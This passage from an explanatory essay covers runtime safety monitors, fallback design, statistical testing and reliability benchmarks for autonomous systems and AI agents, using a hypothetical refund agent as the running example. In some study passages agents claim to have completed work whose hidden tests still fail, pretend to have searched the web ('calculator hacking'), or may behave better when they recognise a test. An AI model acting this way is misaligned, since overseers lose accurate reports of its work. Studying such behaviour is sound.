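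This moves the difficulty to the measurements. If a neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle, it may be wrong in the same conditions that mislead the controller. The bridge assumptions are that the measured distance is accurate, the brakes achieve the stated rate, and the delay never exceeds its limit. Engineers can test the brakes and the delay directly, but they can test the distance estimate only on known kinds of obstacle.

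### A demonstration with simulated aircraft

Some systems have no backup controller simple enough to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof with a check during operation:

1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller proposes a series of commands to follow it.
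3. The monitor calculates where the whole series would lead. If the system would stay safe throughout and finish in a state where it can remain safe, the monitor permits the first command and stores the rest as an emergency plan.
4. If the series fails the check, the system carries out the emergency plan it stored earlier.

The system therefore always has a plan that has passed the check, and neither controller needs to be correct. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16 fighters occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. In another, the architecture kept several robots from colliding. The proof requires a safe plan at the start and an accurate model of how the aircraft move. Engineers can compare the model with flight data, but unusual weather or damage could still make it wrong. A poor backup controller would not invalidate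 the proof, but it would interrupt the mission more often.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a design for a real aircraft with two layers of protection. A run-time assurance module first filters the neural network's commands. A separate component then gives control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds preset limits or the pilot requests it. The automatic handover relies on the reported position, so if that position is wrong, only the pilot can trigger a handover.

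In the traditional design, the safety controller keeps control permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the learned controller take over again and retrained it during operation. They applied this to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. Engineers who let the learned controller resume must also prove that the system is in a recoverable state when it does, preferably with a margin, since control might otherwise pass back and forth. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it never depended on the earlier version of the learned controller.

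### When the cautious action caused the trouble

Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. The assistant advises the car but doesn't take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

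On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. In a filing to the state's regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day:

- **From noon**, the cars encountered dark traffic lights without notable problems.
- **At about 5 pm**, requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions.
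- **At about 5:55 pm**, Waymo suspended its service and sped up the return of its cars.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

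The remaining stops ended when someone retrieved the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one emergency crew waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

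The cars could often handle dark junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

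For a single car, waiting for advice is a reasonable fallback. The fleet had a problem because one event made many cars ask at once. As an invented example, suppose ten assistants each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with eight requests a minute, but at 15 a minute the queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. A certificate based on the average number of requests would not account for this, because the conditions that cause alarms can also overload the people who answer them. To check the capacity, an outsider would need the ratio of assistants to cars, which SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose at a hearing in March 2026.

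A car that stops in a traffic lane may also not have reached a safe state. The standard for automated driving uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith calls for a minimum requirement for what counts as one. He suggests that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may belong in a lower class of automation than Waymo's. He also points out that a power cut could have disabled wireless communication, leaving the cars with no remote help.

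Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for help, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region need not ask for help at dark traffic lights, a product director told the hearing, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue but removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do without it, although the figure may include crossings that an assistant confirmed. The remedy is also specific to power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

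### Stopping, undoing and asking in software

A software agent has no braking distance, but it too can pass a point after which no fallback helps. For the refund agent, this point is the call that sends the money. What a fallback can achieve depends on the step at which the alarm comes:

| The agent has just | If it stops here | Can the system undo the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order | Nothing has changed | No need |
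| Marked the order as refunded | The record is wrong, and the customer has no money | Yes, by restoring the record |
| Sent the payment | The money has gone | No |
| Received a timeout from the payment service | Nobody knows whether the money has gone | Only the bank can tell |

Stopping is therefore safe only at some steps. The shop's engineers could prove that the agent can always stop safely before the payment call, and that no payment goes out while an alarm is active.

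The engineers can also delay the point after which an action can't be undone. If the shop holds each approved payment for 24 hours, even a slow monitor may raise an alarm in time to cancel it. Customers then wait an extra day, and the delay only helps if the alarm comes within the 24 hours and the cancellation works. Many other actions, such as emailing private data, can be delayed in the same way but can't be undone once they take effect.

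The agent has to ask someone before taking an irreversible action that can't wait until the monitor is certain. The practical question is how often it must ask.

### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes *T* decisions in a row. At each step, the agent acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities over all *T* steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor.

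Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, using the mentor's action for input *x*′ on input *x* changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero as *T* grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

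The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk of catastrophe, and asking about one section gives no information about the others. With a million decisions, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the average risk from a wrong action is 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess in those sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million decisions is about one in 77,000.

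The agent could solve this example by asking once in every section, which would take 10,000 questions. But for larger *T*, the proof can always use more sections than the agent has questions. The number of sections must also grow more slowly than *T*. If there were as many sections as decisions, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

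Regret and the share of inputs on which the agent asks its mentor both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. This holds if the family has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. It also holds, with inputs in any order, if the family has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner.

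The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the answers. This keeps the number of mistakes small. To keep the risk from each mistake small, the algorithm also queries the mentor whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. If the mentor has done so, the action is nearly as safe as the one the mentor would take now.

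### When actions change what comes next

In that first model, the agent's score doesn't reflect lost opportunities. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the theory to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions can't be undone. Their example is a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent can't learn which is which by trying, because it never gets a second attempt, but it can find out by asking the mentor once.

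Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful because it does as well as anyone can there. Under essentially the same assumptions as before, they prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question both approach zero. They do this by showing that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

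The improvement can be extremely slow. With *n* numbers describing each situation, the bound on the share of questions shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many decisions when *n* is 1, and about 4.2 million times as many when *n* is 10. In the second case, a refund agent that starts with a month of requests would need some 350,000 years to halve it. The actual share may fall faster than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing records could help considerably.

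The algorithm must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The shop can search its records for similar requests that clerks decided differently. Any such pair with serious consequences would cast doubt on local generalization, though only for familiar kinds of request.

### An agent that assumes the worst

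*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent starts with a large collection of *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each model a probability and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Before acting, it adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

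Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. Paying a doubtful refund is worth 1 under the first model, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, while leaving the claim open is worth 0.5 under all three. With β at 95%, the agent considers only the first two models, and it pays because the worst value of paying is 0.8. With β at 99%, it also considers the third model, which lowers the worst value of paying to 0, so it leaves the claim open.

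The agent also has a mentor. It samples a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero.

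Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event *E* that a computer can recognise within given limits of time and memory, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* *w*),

where *w* is the initial probability of the true world-model and *c* depends on *E*. The designers don't need to know what *E* is.

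The proof uses the two-world argument, with a false model that agrees with the true one until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so their relative probability stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the false model, so any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or leaves the choice to the mentor.

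The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.99999%. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of harm that have happened before. Almost every shop has issued a wrong refund, so the theorem wouldn't rule out another.

The collection must contain the true world-model. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every model a computer could in principle simulate, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. They acknowledge that the agent is tractable only for very simple collections, which are much less likely to contain the true model. Practical approximations may keep some of the agent's caution, but they would need their own proof.

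### If the mentor is absent, slow or wrong

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. In the theory, the mentor answers before the next step, however many agents are asking. The Waymo cars had no such mentor on the evening of the power cut. Plaut and colleagues note that a mentor may not always be available, and they name learning without one as future work.

A mentor can also be wrong. Suppose the mentor is a clerk, and each decision the clerk makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 100,000 decisions, the clerk's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 0.005%. The agent's regret can't exceed this, so guaranteeing low regret does practically nothing to ensure safety. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor may fail to recognise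 a dangerous series of actions, even one they would never take themselves. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask "What would you do?" than "May I do this?" Waymo's cars asked something closer to the second question.

A system that requests advice may get no answer, so it needs a second fallback that works without one. Where a safe state exists, engineers can set a time limit for the answer and prove that the system can still reach that state when the time is up. A car, for example, might have to request advice while it can still pull over. If some states have no safe way out, the operating conditions must exclude them, and a shield must keep the system from entering them. An aircraft over the ocean cannot stop, so its safety controller must be able to fly it to an airport.

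The refund shop has an easier task because delaying a refund by a few days does little harm, but it still has to plan for a surge in alarms. If a fault in the payment service sets off alarms on 5,000 requests in one day and the clerks can review 200 a day, the last customer waits 25 days. The shop's certificate should therefore state how many alarms the clerks can review a day and what happens to the rest.

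## Testing under changed conditions

The refund shop's fallback depends on facts that nobody can prove from the code, such as how many outside requests the monitor misses and what the agent does after a timeout, so the engineers have to test them. The number of trials and the conditions under which they are run determine what a test establishes.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the monitor misses each outside request with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of *n* such requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

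(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

The shop needs 299 outside requests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the missed-detection rate is below 1%. It receives 100 a month, so this takes about three months. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outside requests, or 25 years of traffic.

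These numbers are minimums. A test that allows one miss needs 473 requests to show a missed-detection rate below 1%. A monitor that meets the target can also easily fail the test, since one with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 requests. To pass nine times out of ten, a monitor must miss no more than about 1 request in 2,800.

Finding the outside requests is expensive too. The shop can't use the monitor to find them, because the requests that matter most are the ones it misses. Clerks would have to read all roughly 299,000 requests that arrive in those three months, which would cost about €900,000 at €3 a review. The engineers could instead write 299 gift-card requests in a week, but the bound would then cover only requests like those.

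The trials must also be independent. If one fraudster sent 200 of the 299 requests with the same wording, the test has only about 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 1%.

### Failure rates that testing can't show

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula. They consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails, which would take 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

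Testers can't avoid impractically long testing by measuring how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this decline to data from six programs and calculated that finding the last bug that must be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also concluded that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. They didn't think the targets were absurd, since even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But testing brings diminishing returns, because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. In one command and control system, total testing time rose from 22 times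 the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures to about 70 times after 130.

Two of Littlewood and Strigini's warnings apply to much more modest reliability targets. First, a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the program for a long time without a failure. If the shop's engineers retrain the monitor after a miss, they have to start counting failure-free running time from zero again. Second, a measured reliability applies only to the environment in which it was measured. Littlewood and Strigini thought accurate predictions were possible for many programs with modest goals, provided that the test cases statistically represent actual use, but they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

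### Making rare conditions common

*Accelerated testing* is meant to yield more information from each hour of testing. Pan and colleagues list three ways to do this: running more tasks, using harder inputs, and making the surroundings harsher, for example by introducing tool faults.

Running more tasks helps if a system is used rarely but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that receives one input a month and takes 0.1 seconds to test on each input, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days. They add that rarely used systems usually take longer to test on each input, and that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct.

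The refund agent could process 30,000 stored requests in about ten days at 30 seconds each. But a month of traffic contains only 100 outside requests, and replaying each of them 300 times wouldn't create 30,000 independent cases.

Testing under harsher conditions can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the payment service times out in 1 of every 1,000 refunds, and the shop wants to show that timeouts cause double payments in fewer than 1 in 50,000 refunds. With ordinary traffic, this takes about 150,000 refunds without a double payment. If the engineers force a timeout in every trial, about 150 trials are enough. If none of those trials produces a double payment, the engineers can conclude that fewer than 2% of timeouts cause one. Because only 1 in 1,000 refunds times out, that is fewer than 1 in 50,000 refunds.

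This calculation assumes that the forced timeouts resemble real ones and that the rate of 1 in 1,000 is right and will stay the same. The shop can check both against its logs. The result does not cover double payments with other causes.

### Tool faults, altered interfaces and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues applied three kinds of change to the same tasks. They injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 20%. They altered the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming parameters or changing data formats. They also had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".

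The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and had release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues then calculated twelve scores between 0 and 1:

| Group | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed |
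| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults divided by the ordinary success rate, at most 1 |
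| | Interfaces | The same ratio with altered interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
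| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity where it does (0.25, 0.5 or 1) |

These scores separate reliability from ability by design. An agent that fails a task five times out of five has an outcome consistency of 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five has 0.04. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 72% has a robustness of 0.80, while one whose rate falls from 40% to 38% has 0.95. The shop would still prefer the agent that falls to 72%, so a certificate needs the success rates as well as the robustness ratio.

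The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic errors.

Most models scored close to the maximum for tool faults and altered interfaces. They differed much more in handling paraphrases, and the newest models were generally only modestly better at it. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents could recover from real technical failures yet do worse when the wording changed. Robustness was not systematically related to task difficulty.

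Calibration improved more steadily than discrimination, and both were somewhat worse on GAIA's harder tasks. Outcome consistency was low throughout, even though the models' randomness setting was at zero wherever users could change it. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The scoring method may partly explain this, because robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and most models had little room to improve on two of the three parts of robustness. The scoring method is less likely to explain the models' low consistency.

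The high robustness scores are weak evidence for a certificate. Rabanser and colleagues say that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice, and they used one program to run the agents on each benchmark. The τ-bench sample is also small, with 26 tasks. Even if an agent had completed all of them under injected faults, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 11%. The five attempts at each task can't be counted as separate tasks, because attempts at the same task aren't independent.

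### Starting from someone else's unfinished work

Most benchmarks start each task from a clean state. In the refund shop, an earlier agent might have marked an order as refunded and stopped before sending the money. The next agent could then read "refunded" and close the case.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on leftovers of this kind. Three inexpensive models first attempted tasks from two benchmarks: DeepSWE, where each task concerns a code repository, and Terminal-Bench, where it concerns a whole machine with its files and installed software. When a model declared the work complete but hidden tests still failed, the researchers kept the final state, which gave them 198 starting states from 111 tasks. A new agent then received the original request and one of these states, with no hint that an earlier attempt had failed.

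The request, hidden tests and budget were the same as for a clean start. All five agents did worse with inherited work:

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
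| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 percentage points from a clean start but lost by 15.2 points when taking over unfinished work. A clean-start score would therefore be a poor guide to which agent should continue work already in progress.

The inherited work usually looked finished. The median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Li and colleagues describe *acceptance bias*, in which the agent judges what remains to be done from the existing work and doesn't compare that work with the request. In 59% to 88% of failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. From a clean start, the same agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests. Every agent inspected the inherited changes, but none discarded them to start over.

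In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash looked through the changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without editing a file. It reported that it had implemented the requested package, although 11 hidden tests still failed. GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, while three other agents did so in at most 2 of 30.

The researchers selected these states because the work was wrong, so the drop doesn't predict how an agent would perform when it takes over an average piece of work. The agents also received no warning. The refund shop could instruct its agent to compare every inherited order with the bank's records, but it would need a separate test to see whether this works.

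### Surroundings that change mid-task

Conditions can also change after the agent has begun. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated office software where a value changed after the agent had seen it. In one task, the agent booked a clinic appointment whose location changed. In the other, it approved insurance claims while the reimbursement limit changed. The correct payment was the claim minus the deductible, or the current limit if that was lower. For example, for a claim of €900 with a deductible of €100, reducing the limit from €1,000 to €600 lowers the correct payment from €800 to €600.

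The value changed in every run the researchers compared. Only the information shown before the final decision differed, and the agent could always return to the original page:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 correct | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
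| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, a reminder worked much less well than showing the information itself, and the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs. This suggests that the refund shop could take the simple precaution of displaying the current refund period whenever the agent is about to approve a payment.

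Opus 5 did much better on insurance claims because it looked up the policy again in all ten runs where nothing extra was shown. It may have done so because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval. The same model can therefore pass one test of changing conditions and fail another.

The samples are small, so even ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% (95% upper bound). After a correction for twelve tests, showing the clinic's current location was still significantly better than giving a reminder (*p* = 0.003), but Sonnet 5's improvement was no longer significant (*p* = 0.078).

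### Checking that the change really happened

A test of changed conditions can go wrong without anyone noticing. If the software around the refund agent silently retries a failed call, the agent may never see the injected timeout, in which case its success doesn't show that it can handle one. If the insurance limit changes before the agent first reads it, the agent never holds an outdated value, so the test can't show whether one would mislead it.

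Before any model runs, Kadu and colleagues check five things:

1. The change happens once, at the planned moment, after the software has shown the old value. It affects nothing else.
2. The screens show the information intended for that version of the test.
3. A scripted agent that takes the right steps can still complete the task.
4. A scripted agent with the weakness under test fails.
5. The grader accepts valid records and rejects deliberately corrupted ones.

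The fourth check is easy to forget. If a script that never rereads the refund policy passes the changed-policy test, the test can't detect an agent with that fault.

Before counting a run's result, the researchers must confirm from the logs that the change occurred and that the promised information reached the agent. They may replace a run if the model's provider had an outage, but they must count a run as a failure if the agent uses up its permitted actions. Otherwise, they could discard inconvenient results as technical problems.

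These checks and later audits uncovered 11 defects in the researchers' test system, seven of which were in the code when it graded earlier runs. Kadu and colleagues also tested the complete system on corrupted records. In a set of cases that an AI model specified from the rules alone, the system accepted none of 26 corrupted records as clean. In a second set, which another AI agent designed and generated, the system caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, compared with 4 for simple log checks. But it accepted 12 as clean and rejected 3 of 16 valid records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in that set. Even so, an outside auditor would have reason to examine some of the raw logs.

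For inherited work, Li and colleagues had two people check that each earlier attempt was coherent and that the hidden tests matched the request. They then rebuilt the state and confirmed that the original tests still failed.

Errors in the answer key can also make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Removing those tasks noticeably improved the agents' calibration scores.

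### Replaying past conversations with a new model

All these tests contain only changes that somebody chose. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead took their test conditions from actual use:

1. They drew a random sample of past conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other language models counted the known kinds.
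4. After the new model's release, the researchers measured real conversations in the same way and compared the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

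The simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was possible. The prompts were right in 7. A simple forecast of no change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The simulation is therefore most useful when the new model behaves differently from the old one.

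The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation's software and the real system. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

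Replayed conversations are also hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% to 100% of ordinary evaluations. This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Such behaviour could also distort results from injected faults.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. Rerunning last month's refunds against the real payment service would send the money again. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. It could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. A second model then tried to identify the real run in pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the simulating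 model lacked those resources, the figure was 11.6%. The simulation was convincing with them, but the forecast errors above come from ChatGPT conversations, which excluded OpenAI's coding agent and programs that use its models through an API.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as with the forced timeouts.

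Past traffic also can't represent uses that didn't exist when it was recorded. A new tool or a more capable model may attract different requests, and because the users' messages are fixed in a replay, nobody can react to what the new model writes. Forecasts were less accurate when the replayed conversations were less like current use. The average error was a factor of 2.44 for a public collection from 2023 and 2024, whose users had received free access to older models, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues tested successive GPT-5 models, and they warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

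If the refund shop starts to sell concert tickets in November, its engineers can't test how the agent handles ticket refunds by replaying October's requests, however many they replay. They can write ticket requests to find obvious faults before the launch. After the launch, clerks could decide every ticket refund while the agent only records what it would have done. If the agent agrees with the clerks on 299 independent requests in a row, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the agent and clerks would disagree on fewer than 1% of such requests, as long as ticket requests stay the same.

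## Checking what a language-model agent says about its own limits

Having clerks decide every ticket refund takes a lot of work. The shop could avoid most of that work if the agent flagged the requests it can't judge. A language model will state its confidence when asked, but this confidence only works as a detector if it is lower when the agent is wrong than when it is right, including on kinds of request the engineers never tested.

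### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer many trivia questions 30 times each, then trained them to predict from the question alone how often they would be right. Without further training, the predictions changed when the prompt included new information. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

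On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues then tried other tasks, and compared this model with one that had trained on the first four tasks in the table:

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
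| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The drop from 0.86 to 0.61 is large in practice. If the confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the questions the model can answer catches 61% of those it can't answer on trivia, but only 18% on stories. The 18% figure assumes that somebody resets the threshold for stories. The model trained only on trivia gave low confidence to story questions in general, so the old threshold might have flagged nearly all of them.

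An engineer also could not have corrected for the error in advance, because its direction varied. The model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks, but after training on four tasks it was overconfident on school maths.

The school maths row is the most relevant to the refund shop, because neither model had trained on that task. More varied training improved discrimination there from 0.62 to 0.75, so it may well help with the next unfamiliar kind of request. But the shop can't tell from these figures how well its own agent would do on gift cards.

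### Why scoring rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing, as does an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. On 100 questions with a 10% chance of success each, a model that always guesses scores about 10 points and gives about 90 wrong answers, while a model that always abstains scores 0 and gives no wrong answers.

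Suppose each wrong answer costs *c* points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

The shop can work out the penalty from its costs. With the earlier figures of €3 for a review and €200 for a wrong payment, deciding without a review saves €3 when the agent is right and costs an extra €197 when it is wrong. The penalty is therefore about 66 times the reward, and the agent should decide alone only if it is more than 98.5% sure.

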